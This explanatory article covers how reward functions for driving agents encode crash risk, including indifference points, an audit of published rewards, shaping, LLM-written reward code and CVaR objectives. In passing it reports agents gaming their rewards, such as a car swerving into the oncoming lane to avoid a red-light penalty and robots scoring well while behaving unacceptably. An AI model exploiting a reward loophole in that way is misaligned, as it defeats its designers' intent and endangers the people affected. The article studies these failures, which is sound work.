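# Setting risk and value objectives for autonomous systems, and whether fixed objectives hold in new conditions

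## What is specified when an autonomous system is trained

An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or pilotless aircraft, is a machine that chooses its own actions without a person directing each one. Someone still has to state in advance what the machine should achieve and how much danger is acceptable. For a machine that learns, these requirements are numbers, such as a reward for reaching a destination and a penalty for a collision. The objective is the quantity that training maximises or minimises. The risk tolerance is the chance of harm that designers accept in exchange for a benefit, such as finishing a trip. Designers usually fix both before deployment, but traffic law, the purpose of a journey and the streets keep changing. An objective that produced good behaviour under the old conditions may or may not do so under the new ones.

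### Reward, return and policy

Many research teams train driving software by reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. A program drives a simulated car, and after every step (a tenth of a second, say) a rule called the reward function gives it a number, positive for good events and negative for bad ones. The sum of these numbers over a run is the return. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the car observes to what it does, and training adjusts the policy until it earns a high return on average. If R<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, the return is G = R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub> + … + R<sub>T</sub>, and the objective is J(π) = E[G], the expected return under policy π. Engineers who build planners tend to use a cost function instead, which gives a number to keep low. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats cost as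 reward with the sign reversed.

Suppose a finished trip scores 1, a crash scores −10 and nothing else counts. Policy A finishes 99 trips in every 100 and crashes on the other, so its average return is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89. Policy B waits at every doubtful junction. It finishes 90 trips, never crashes and runs out of time on the remaining 10, so its average is 0.90, slightly better than A's. If the crash penalty is cut to 5, A rises to 0.94 while B stays at 0.90, so training favours the policy that crashes. The two policies tie at a penalty of 9. Choosing between 5 and 10 therefore decides whether one crash per hundred trips is acceptable, without anyone having to write that down. Under the penalty of 10, a car that crashes on one trip in eleven and finishes the rest averages zero, the same as a parked car. This break-even crash rate is known as the indifference point.

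The average also determines how much a rare disaster matters. A crash on one trip in 10,000, at a penalty of 10, lowers the average return by about 0.001, the same amount as failing to finish one extra trip in 1,000.

### Values set in the simulator

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) list every reward for a policy that they hope to put in a real car in Tartu, Estonia. The car gains 0.25 for each waypoint, an intermediate point on its route; waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. It loses reward for hitting vehicles or the road border, running a red light, and accelerating or braking harshly. Smaller terms reward keeping to the lane and keeping moving. The team tested the car with every weight at the top of its training range. At those settings, running a red light subtracts 1 and a collision at 10 metres per second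 subtracts 2, which is the reward for eight waypoints, or about forty seconds of clear driving. A collision also ends the run, so the car loses any reward it would have gained later.

An outcome missing from the list has no weight, and the Tartu list has no term for stop signs. The city's digital map stores stop signs and yield signs as one kind of line, and yield signs are much more common there, so the team treated every such line as a yield sign. They then ran the policy in CARLA, a public driving simulator that counts stop signs in its scoring, and watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62% of them, the car had no other vehicle to respond to and drove on. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The team attributes the violations to the missing reward. If that is right, most of them resulted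 from the decision to treat every such line as a yield sign.

Designers must also decide how much the penalty should rise with the severity of a crash. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes the simplest design as a flat penalty for any collision, which treats a scrape in a car park the same as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Other designs scale the penalty with speed, and the choice of scaling is a value judgement. Between 5 and 20 metres per second, the Tartu penalty doubles, while the penalty under a formula in the review that uses the square of the speed increases almost sixteen times. Abouelazm and colleagues found no engineering standard that defines safety in a form a reward designer could use.

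The choice of training scenes can also shift the balance between safety and progress, even when the reward stays the same. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Google, Berkeley and the American robotaxi company Waymo, describes a driving policy whose reward covers only two outcomes, coming too close to another vehicle and coming too close to the road edge. The policy learns the rest of its driving by imitating more than 100,000 miles of recorded trips in San Francisco. The two terms have equal weight by default, but the maximum penalty per step is 1 for touching another vehicle and 2 for being a metre or more off the road. A policy trained on all scenes crashed or left the road in 3.72% of the hardest ten-second test segments, compared with 2.59% for one trained on only the most difficult tenth of scenes. The second policy also covered less ground, about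 88% of the distance the human driver had covered, compared with about 95% for the first, although the 88% figure varied widely between training runs. Adding a small explicit reward for progress recovered some distance with little loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse.

Developers also choose how the other traffic in the simulator behaves. Lu and colleagues replayed recorded vehicles, which do not react to the car in training. In 15 of the 40 failures they classified for their policy, a replayed vehicle ran into the car because the car had departed from the original recording. The Tartu team used self-play, in which the same policy controls the other moving vehicles. Each vehicle receives its own random reward weights as an input, a technique called reward conditioning. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) also uses it to mix cautious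 and aggressive drivers. But in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), planners trained through self-play almost never crashed among traffic that drove as they did, and did worse among vehicles that followed a different traffic model. Waymo wants simulated traffic that reacts, and in February it introduced a generative model that can produce rare events such as a vehicle coming the wrong way (Waymo, 2026).

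Designers must specify even how the traffic lights behave. In the Tartu simulator, the lights are off in half of all episodes. In the rest, they change at random, holding each state for between half a second and ten seconds.

### Limits on the road and the test for release

The Tartu car has not yet reached the street, so this section uses Waymo as the example for the later stages. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer on board each car. The layer checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop when a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. This is meant as a hard constraint, a limit that no gain elsewhere can override. A crash penalty of 2 is not a hard constraint, because the reward for nine waypoints outweighs it. Waymo also describes the layer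 as AI-based and says it draws on reinforcement learning, so some of its judgements presumably depend on training too. Other systems compare candidate paths while driving and take the one with the lowest cost. Engineers can edit such a cost function, or a limit in a checking layer, without retraining the policy that proposes the paths.

A third set of values, the release criterion, defines the evidence of safety that a developer or regulator requires before the car may operate. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each new release. One compares predicted collisions per million miles, broken down by severity, with a benchmark from human driving. Another covers improper stops and stranded cars, and another covers compliance with the rules of the road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated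 Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers produce one part of this evidence. They run the candidate software through a fixed set of simulated conflicts and total the collisions and serious injuries. Approval also sets the operating domain (the places, speeds, weather and times in which the car may run) and the mileage the fleet may drive.

The overall test in Waymo's process is the "absence of unreasonable risk". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) reports that EU Regulation 2022/1426 and UN Regulation 157 use the same idea, with human driving as the baseline. Another test, positive risk balance, requires an automated car to carry a lower risk of injury and death than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) presents this test alongside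 a French rule that a new system must be at least as good overall as the systems that came before it.

The training objective, the run-time rules and the release criterion are different things, though people often confuse them. A stop sign shows the difference. The Tartu training objective does not penalize driving past it. A run-time rule could still veto any path that crosses the line without a stop, whatever the policy had learned. A release criterion could require that the car miss no more than a set share of the stop signs it meets. Failing that criterion would keep the car off the street but would not change how it drives. Favarò and colleagues make a related point about the measures Waymo tracks from one release to the next, which show whether the software is improving and which the company does not intend as a cost function.

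A car's reward function alone is therefore not enough to tell how dangerous the car is on the road. A developer can use a lenient crash penalty in training and still require the car to pass a strict test before release, and a severe penalty does not ensure a safe car if training goes badly.

Outsiders can seldom compare the two for a commercial car. Waymo says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that its software receives rewards and penalties in simulation, but it doesn't list them. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo is still relatively open, and claims in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that no developer of autonomous vehicles had shared as much about its safety process before. Much of the evidence on objectives therefore comes from research systems, and much of the evidence on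 commercial cars comes from official filings such as recall reports. Research papers also leave out details. Of ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function and the settings around it, and they had to write to the other papers' authors.

### Three kinds of change

Once these values are set, conditions can stop matching them in three ways. The simplest is a rule change. The Tartu team found an example when they inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. The car had learned to drive in a simulator that penalised it only for touching the line during red, whereas CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction.

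A car's purpose can also change while the law and the streets stay the same. Suppose its weights favour a smooth ride for passengers, and an operator then uses it to deliver urgent medical supplies. The penalty on hard acceleration is now too high. Armies prepare people for such changes with commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits.

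The last possibility is a situation that nobody foresaw. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear, where the sensible response may be to turn round. When a legislature amends a law or an operator takes on a new job, somebody knows that the objective needs review, but with an unforeseen event the first sign that it needs review may be the car's own behaviour.

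### A wrong objective and a wrongly learned goal

A trained system can behave badly for two different reasons. Misspecification means that the written objective differs from what its designers or the public want. Goal misgeneralisation means that the objective was correct, but the agent learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training, and pursues it competently in new conditions.

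In the other 16% of the violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car got past a red light by swinging into the oncoming lane. Their simulator represents a light as a coloured line across the entry lane only, so a car that drives around the line receives no penalty. This is an example of misspecification and also of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that satisfies the objective as written but defeats its purpose.

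Suppose the team now extends the line across the whole road, so that the penalty is right, but every red light in training happens to come with cars crossing ahead. A policy that waits for crossing cars then gets exactly the same return as one that waits for the light, so training cannot distinguish between them. When the junction is empty, the first policy drives through the red light, an error called goal misgeneralisation. The reward function would have applied the full penalty if it had still been running.

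To tell the two problems apart, an engineer can score the bad run with the original reward function. If the run scores well, the objective is at fault. If it scores badly and the car was plainly in control, the learned goal is more likely at fault. If the car merely skidded through the junction, it lacked skill, which is a separate problem. The two problems also need different fixes. A better-worded penalty stops the car from swerving into the oncoming lane, but it doesn't correct the car's behavior at the empty junction. That takes training scenes where the light is red and no one is coming. The Tartu simulator probably supplies plenty of those, since its lights change at random, regardless of traffic.

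## Reading the accepted crash risk out of published reward functions

Anyone can calculate the accepted crash risk from the values a reward function assigns to a finished trip and to a crash, but designers rarely publish that calculation. Knox and colleagues did it for other researchers' reward functions in an audit first released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They arbitrarily picked ten for close study and reconstructed each paper's reward function, time step and rules for ending a run.

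The audit has eight checks. A reward function is faulty if it fails any of four: it rewards a style of driving without any guarantee that doing so is harmless, it ranks two trips in an order people would reject, it allows more risk than people would accept, or it contains a loophole that a trained car can exploit, such as circling to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. The other four checks warn of possible problems: a missing outcome, double counting (such as counting a dented bumper in both a collision penalty and a repair bill), tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

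### A crash compared with a parked car

Knox and colleagues' ranking check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that all stakeholders would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison; in the tenth paper's task, a collision appears to be impossible. Seven of the nine scored the car that crashes higher. One of those seven came from a racing video game, so road-safety standards don't apply to it.

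These are the scores for five of the nine:

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Finished trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Two-level planner, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Crossing junctions, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive (driving in crowds), 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The first three fail because the car is rewarded for progress at every metre or time step, while the crash penalty applies once. The reward published with CARLA gives 1 point per metre. Knox and colleagues read the formula as deducting 0.00002 points for wrecking the car and 2 for swerving fully out of the lane, so an accident that involves both cancels about two metres of progress. In the 2020 city-driving system, a crash deducts 1 point, which the car can regain in a tenth of a second.

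A penalty for delay can have the same effect. A 2019 system for driving through roundabouts loses 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision. If a stationary obstacle blocks the road, waiting for more than about ten seconds loses more points than hitting it.

The scores depend on Knox and colleagues' assumptions. They assumed near-ideal driving up to the crash and, where a paper gave no route length, usually a route of one kilometre. They encourage readers to try other values and expect the overall result to hold. It clearly holds for the CARLA reward, because the crash penalty would have to be about 250 times larger to reverse the ranking on a one-kilometre trip.

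### Deriving the indifference point

Ranking the parked car above the crash is a low bar, so the audit also works out each reward function's indifference point. Utility theory, the mathematics of consistent preferences, supplies the method. If someone ranks a crash below staying parked, and staying parked below a finished trip, there is some probability p of finishing at which the gamble of driving is worth exactly as much as staying put:

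G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Here G is the return for each kind of trip. Solving for p gives

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

At this point the car finishes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash, and the crashed trip itself covers half the route. The distance per crash is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose a finished trip scores 100, a parked car 0 and a crash −900. Driving and parking then have the same average score when the probability of finishing a trip is p = 900/1,000 = 0.9, or nine finished trips per crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway through on average, that is 9.5 × 10 = 95 km per crash. Any car that crashes less often than this scores higher on average than a parked one.

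To accept only one crash per million kilometres, a designer would need about 100,000 finished trips per crash. If each finished trip earns a reward of 100, the crash penalty would have to be nearly 10 million. The fixed crash penalties in the audited papers are mostly between 1 and 100.

The seven reward functions that rank the crash above the parked car have no indifference point at all, because even a certain crash halfway outscores staying at home. The other two do have one. For the junction-crossing system p is 0.83, which is about five successful turns per crash, or 0.11 km of driving. LeTS-Drive multiplies its penalty by the square of the impact speed and reaches 1.02 km per crash. (Knox and colleagues print −515.71 as the score for this crash, which omits the speed term, but their final figure matches the −2,342 in the table.)

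For comparison, they estimated the crash rate of drunk teenage drivers by taking the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplying it by 37, an estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than these teenagers. Even under the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they do would still be worth putting on the road.

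The comparison is rough. The teenager's figure counts police-reported crashes on ordinary roads, while LeTS-Drive's counts any collision with a pedestrian or obstacle on a crowded map 40 metres across. LeTS-Drive's short trips also lower its distance per crash. But if its trips were a kilometre long and scored the same, it would still drive only about 26 km per crash, roughly one-eightieth of the teenager's distance.

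### The same check on newer rewards

Sisask and colleagues don't calculate an indifference point for their Tartu policy, but it can be estimated from their published values. With every weight at its maximum, a trip of eight waypoints, or about 400 metres at 10 metres per second, earns 2 points, and a crash at that speed loses 2. If a parked car scores zero and we ignore the smaller terms, a finished trip scores 2 and a crash halfway scores 1 − 2 = −1. Driving and parking then have the same expected score when p, the probability of finishing the trip, is one third, which puts the indifference point at one crash per 400 metres driven.

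Those are the strictest settings. In training, the collision weights are random values from 0 to 1. If a vehicle's weight is below 0.5, the penalty for crashing at that speed is smaller than the one point it earns for the first half of the trip. By this arithmetic, about half the vehicles in the simulator score higher for driving halfway and crashing than for staying parked.

The team randomised the weights to fill the simulator with varied traffic, including drivers who largely ignore collisions, and the frequent waypoint rewards are there to give the policy something to learn from. Neither is a judgement about how much danger the people of Tartu should accept. A collision ends a vehicle's run only at weights of 0.5 and above, and the calculation leaves out the later reward the vehicle then loses.

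*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle, −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and −15 for leaving the road. If only these one-off amounts counted, a car that hit a pedestrian on five of eight trips and arrived on the other three would score zero, the same as a parked car. The reward also has terms for speed, progress and smoothness, and a system can place separate safety constraints on top of its reward, so this calculation covers only part of the design.

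### Why a lenient formula can still produce a careful driver

The indifference point is the highest crash rate at which driving scores at least as well as staying parked. Training optimizes for the highest score, and a car that achieves it may crash far less often. In the example with a penalty of 900, turning a crash into a finished trip gains 1,000 points, as much as ten extra trips. If the car can avoid the crash by braking for two seconds, a much smaller penalty would be enough to teach it to brake. The size of the penalty matters most when driving safely means giving up a lot of reward, for instance when the only safe choice is to wait a long time or abandon the trip.

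There is evidence that a system trained with a lenient reward can still crash rarely. The Tartu reward follows the design of Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system. Sisask and colleagues note that Gigaflow's developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. The cars in that test drove among copies of themselves, so the figure is weak evidence of how they would perform in mixed traffic, but no one could have predicted it from an indifference point of a few hundred metres.

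Because of discounting, the agent also learns to maximize something different from the audited formula. Knox and colleagues added up rewards without discounting, but nearly all the papers trained their agents with a discount, typically multiplying a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay. At ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37% of its full value, and one a minute away for about 0.2%. An agent trained this way weighs a crash mainly against the next ten or twenty seconds of driving, while Knox and colleagues weighed it against a whole trip.

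The formula also doesn't show how a trained network will use what it observes, which can only be learned by testing the network. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) compares two driving agents that differ only in their reward. One reward included a penalty whenever a collision was less than 1.5 seconds away, and the other was minimal. The agent with the penalty gave weight to nearby vehicles even when nothing threatened it. In five of the 16 scenarios where attention and risk were strongly linked, that agent attended more to other vehicles as the danger rose, while the other agent attended less.

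### The objection that large penalties stop the car

If the designer sets a very large crash penalty from the start, the car may never learn to drive. An untrained car crashes constantly, so it soon learns to stand still, which scores best but gives it no driving practice.

*DriveMind* (2025) reports something close to this. Some of its comparison agents, whose only reward was −1 for a collision, settled at speeds near zero. This is weak support for the objection, because no policy can score higher under that reward than staying parked. Stronger support comes from another comparison agent, which had a reward for progress and a collision weight five times as large. It drove comfortably but often too cautiously, which *DriveMind* attributes to the dominance of the safety penalties. If a weight of 5 has this effect, a penalty of 10 million looks unworkable for an agent that is just starting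 to learn.

Knox and colleagues accept the practical problem but reject lenient penalties as the solution. In their view, the reward defines the task and should not depend on how well the current policy drives. A penalty mild enough for a policy early in training becomes too mild as the policy improves. They suggest either starting from a policy that already drives well or raising the penalty during training from a small value to its true value. They did not test either approach in the audit.

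The final stage of such a schedule would be hard in any case. With one crash in 100,000 trips, about 90% of 10,000-trip batches would contain no crash and average 100 points a trip. A batch with one crash would average about −900 points a trip. An algorithm learning from these batches would get almost no information about crashes most of the time, and then a very large correction. Measures designed for rare losses address part of this problem.

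### Reward shaping and tuning by trial and error

Reward shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that usually leads to a good result, on top of the reward for the result itself. Designers of driving systems are tempted to use it because the outcome that matters may come only at the end of a long trip. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used it. Those papers rewarded cars for keeping to the centre of the lane, steering straight, overtaking or staying in the same lane. Each behaviour is sensible most of the time, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over for a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. The racing-game researchers admitted that their car missed the best line because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

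A fuel cost can also conflict with safety, but people pay for fuel, so if its weight is right, trading a little fuel against other outcomes can improve the trip overall. Points for staying in the middle of the lane have no value of their own, so a car drives worse if it gives up something useful to collect them.

Some forms of shaping avoid this. In the best-known form, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, the designer assigns each situation a potential, Φ, such as minus the remaining distance to the destination. Without discounting, the bonus for a step is Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation). Over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the last potential minus the first. A car that drives in a circle gains no net bonus, and if every run ends at the same potential, the bonuses cannot change which policy is best. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping,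 but none offered such a guarantee or separated the shaping from the true reward. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, still lists distance from the lane centre among the most common reward terms.

Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they designed their reward functions. All eight wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This may explain why the audit found no spectacular loopholes, since a designer who saw a car driving in circles would fix the formula. It also means that the numbers may reflect what made one algorithm learn well rather than a decision about how much risk to accept.

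Booth et al. (2023) tested the practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Their experiments confirmed that a reward can become overfitted to a particular learning algorithm and its settings, and they found signs of the same problem when they observed experts designing rewards. The experts also tended to judge each action on its own, although the algorithm maximises the sum over a whole run. That habit could produce the pattern in the audit. A crash penalty of 10 looks severe next to 1 point per step, but it is small next to the several hundred points a car earns over several hundred steps.

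Language models can now do the tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods. In most of them, a model writes reward code, trains a simulated robot with it and uses the results to revise the code. None of the tasks involve driving. Two of the researchers rated recordings of the trained robots. Nine of 67 policies for walking or crawling reached at least three quarters of the benchmark score, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Automation makes tuning faster, but someone still has to check whether a robot that scores well also behaves acceptably.

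### Pricing outcomes in money

Tuning persists partly because the terms of a driving reward have no common unit, so it is not obvious how to add seconds of delay, a traffic fine and a broken leg. Knox and colleagues propose money as the common unit, which makes the return the expected change in net profit across everyone the trip affects. They knew of no driving system trained on such an objective.

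American agencies already price the risk of death using a value of statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in that risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk, the value is $11.6 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation used in 2020. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth $20 to everyone involved, after costs. Counting deaths alone, driving would be no better than leaving the car parked if it caused one death per 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million km. A designer who states the rate this way makes it possible for a regulator or a passenger to dispute it.

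Other outcomes are harder to put a value on. If the reward is proportional to the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would prefer the second taxi. The value of getting partway also depends on the errand, since a passenger on the way to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or may want a snack. Breaking the law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and the fine does not cover the harm the offence does to other people.

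### What changed after the audit

Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed driving rewards from a wider set of papers (2024, last revised March 2026) and found many of the same faults. Most of the rewards just added their terms together. Researchers had set the collision penalties by hand, and a penalty means little on its own because its effect depends on the size of every other term. None of the rewards changed with the driving context, and none included fuel or other running costs. They found only one method for validating a reward function, the set of eight checks, and they consider it impractical to apply by hand to something as complex as driving, especially the search for loopholes.

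Software can automate parts of that work. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses a program that examines every state of a formal model, and one query tests whether gains in other parts of the reward can ever make up for a loss of safety reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score that measures how closely a reward function's ranking of outcomes matches a person's, though the quality of the preferences the person gives limits how reliable the score is.

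Three of the review's researchers then worked with other colleagues on a new reward, described in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the blocked road, where a collision can lose the car fewer points than waiting. The new reward has no penalty for running out of time. It adds a penalty at every step for driving dangerously close to other vehicles or obstacles, based partly on a formula for safe distances, so the car loses points before it hits anything.

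They tested it in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. The cars trained at seven junctions and then drove at three new ones, with other vehicles and obstacles placed at random. One car had the full reward. Another had the same reward without the risk term, and a third had only traffic rules and progress. All three had the same network and the same amount of training. The results for the first two, as shares of test runs, were:

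| Traffic density | Collisions without risk term | Collisions with risk term | Off road without risk term | Off road with risk term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that collisions fell by 21% on average. Their table shows that this is a fall of 21 percentage points, from about 51% of runs to 30%, or about 42% in relative terms. They compared their reward with a reduced version of itself, which isolates the effect of the risk term but doesn't show how the design compares with other groups' rewards. Departures from the road rose by almost ten percentage points, offsetting nearly half of the gain. They describe this as a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and finishing the task.

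The penalty for a crash remained low. Reaching the goal earns up to 50 points, and a collision loses between 25 and 50, depending on speed. Counting only those amounts, a car that crashed at full speed on every second trip and earned the full 50 points on the others would average zero, the same as a parked car. A stationary car also still loses an eighth of a point per step for missing its target speed, so after 200 steps it has lost 25 points, equal to the smallest collision penalty.

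## What a fixed objective can express in theory

Most of the driving rewards described so far add up weighted terms, and training then maximises the average total. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that anything people mean by a goal can be stated as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out for which goals it holds.

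### When one number is enough

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles. The outcome of each gamble is a history, meaning everything the agent observes and does during a run. Four of their conditions come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
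- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers "A on heads, C on tails" to "B on heads, C on tails", whatever C is and however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B. The indifference point of a driving reward is a mix of this kind, with a finished trip as A, a parked car as B and a crash as C.

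Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function u ranks the gambles by their expected utility. That alone doesn't give a usable reward, because the reward for a step might depend on everything that happened before it. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends only on the step. The utility of step t followed by history h is then

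u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

This is the discounted return, with a reward r that depends only on the latest step. The result holds in both directions, so a goal that no such reward can express must violate at least one of the five conditions or one of the underlying assumptions about what a goal is.

A simple goal can violate the fifth. Suppose a car passes two junctions and may turn left then right, or right then left, but may not turn the same way twice. If a reward scores each turn separately and gives both permitted routes the same total, the two forbidden routes have the same average score as the permitted ones, because each pair of routes contains the same four turns. At least one forbidden route therefore scores as well as a permitted one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) introduced examples of this type and efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists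 and, if so, construct it. In this example, letting the reward for the second turn depend on the first solves the problem.

Psychologists have shown that people's choices often break the conditions. Bowling and colleagues answer that a person can state a consistent goal and still pursue it inconsistently. That is a fair defence of a goal that a designer writes down, but a weaker defence of a reward that software infers from people's choices.

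### What the average hides

Suppose policy A costs 10 on every trip, while policy B costs 900 on one trip in 100 and nothing on the others. B's average cost is 9, so training on the average favours B. Training on the average over the worst 5% of trips favours A instead. One in five of those trips costs 900 under B and the rest cost nothing, so B averages 180 over them, compared with 10 for A.

The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at level α is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. At α = 100% it is the mean, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. B's CVaR is 9/α for any α of 1% or more. A is therefore the better policy at every level below 90%, so a designer doesn't need to be very cautious to reject B.

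CVaR can also be defined as the highest average cost an opponent can cause by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) uses this definition in its analysis. With α at 5%, the opponent can raise the chance of B's accident from 1% to 20%, and 20% of 900 is again 180. For a car trained in simulation, CVaR therefore also shows how high the average cost could be if the simulator understates the chance of accidents.

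### Why the best plan can change midway

When decisions come one after another, the best choice under CVaR can change partway through. Suppose 5% of trips meet a blocked road, which costs 100, and the car must then choose between A and B to get around it. All other trips cost nothing. Before the car sets off, the worst 5% of trips are the blocked ones, which average 110 with A and 109 with B, so the best plan is to use B. Once the car reaches the blockage, the worst 5% of what can still happen averages 10 with A and 180 with B, so A is now the better choice under the same rule.

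Both calculations are correct. As *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) explains, the outcomes that make up the tail change from one stage to the next. At the start, the tail includes every blocked trip, so the rule averages over them, but at the blockage, the tail includes only the worst of the blocked trips.

*Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) describes two responses. A designer can commit to the plan that was best at the start and never revise it, or choose a risk measure that stays consistent over time. The usual consistent measure applies CVaR again at every step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) compares this measure with ordinary CVaR on a small two-step example at a level of 50%. The worst half of the runs have costs of 2 or 4, with an average of 3, which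 is the ordinary CVaR. The step-by-step measure gives 4 because it is calculated as if the bad half of the possibilities occurs at both steps. It is consistent, but it no longer gives the average cost of the worst half of the runs.

To follow the original plan, the car has to remember that it has already paid 100. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that a running total is all the extra memory it needs. Their method starts from another formula for CVaR, where C is the total cost of a trip and b is a threshold:

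CVaR<sub>α</sub>(C) = the minimum over b of { b + E[max(C − b, 0)]/α }

For policy B the best threshold is 0, which gives 0 + 9/0.05 = 180. Once b is fixed, the score depends only on the final total. If the car's state includes the running total, standard planning methods can find the best policy.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that other researchers have extended the same idea to general utility functions and to spectral risk measures, which average CVaR over several levels. This approach makes the problem harder to solve. According to *Beyond CVaR* (2025), the original work proved that a best threshold exists but did not show how to find it. In the larger problem, the agent also receives little reward to learn from along the way. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) aims to remove this difficulty.

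Other researchers tried to save effort by having the agent track its current risk level, a number between 0 and 1, instead of its running total. For several years they believed this gave the best policy. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a counterexample in which the method selects an action that it values at 100. The action's true CVaR, measured in reward, is 0, and another action would have given 50. Godbout and Durand traced the error to its source and proved that, in at least one environment, no single policy of this type is best at every starting risk level. One trained policy with an adjustable level of caution may therefore not be the best available at every setting, and Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

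### Limits and strict priorities

Safety requirements often set a limit on a risk instead of a penalty for it. For example, an operator might want the fastest service possible with a crash probability of at most 0.1% per trip. In a constrained problem like this one, the system maximises one expected total while keeping others within bounds.

Bowling and colleagues point out that constrained problems break the independence condition. Suppose an operator wants the fastest route whose crash probability is within a fixed limit. A slow route has a crash probability of 0.05%, which is within the limit, and a fast one has 0.15%, which is not, so the operator prefers the slow route. If a coin flip decides whether each trip goes ahead, the fast route's crash probability halves to 0.075%, which is within the limit, and the operator prefers it. The preference reverses even though the coin flip has nothing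 to do with either route.

The same arithmetic means that the best policy may have to act at random. If every trip must go ahead, the fastest service within the limit sends half the trips by each route, for an average risk of exactly 0.1%. Passengers on the fast route then face three times the risk of those on the slow route. An operator who would not accept that has to apply the limit to each trip rather than to the average.

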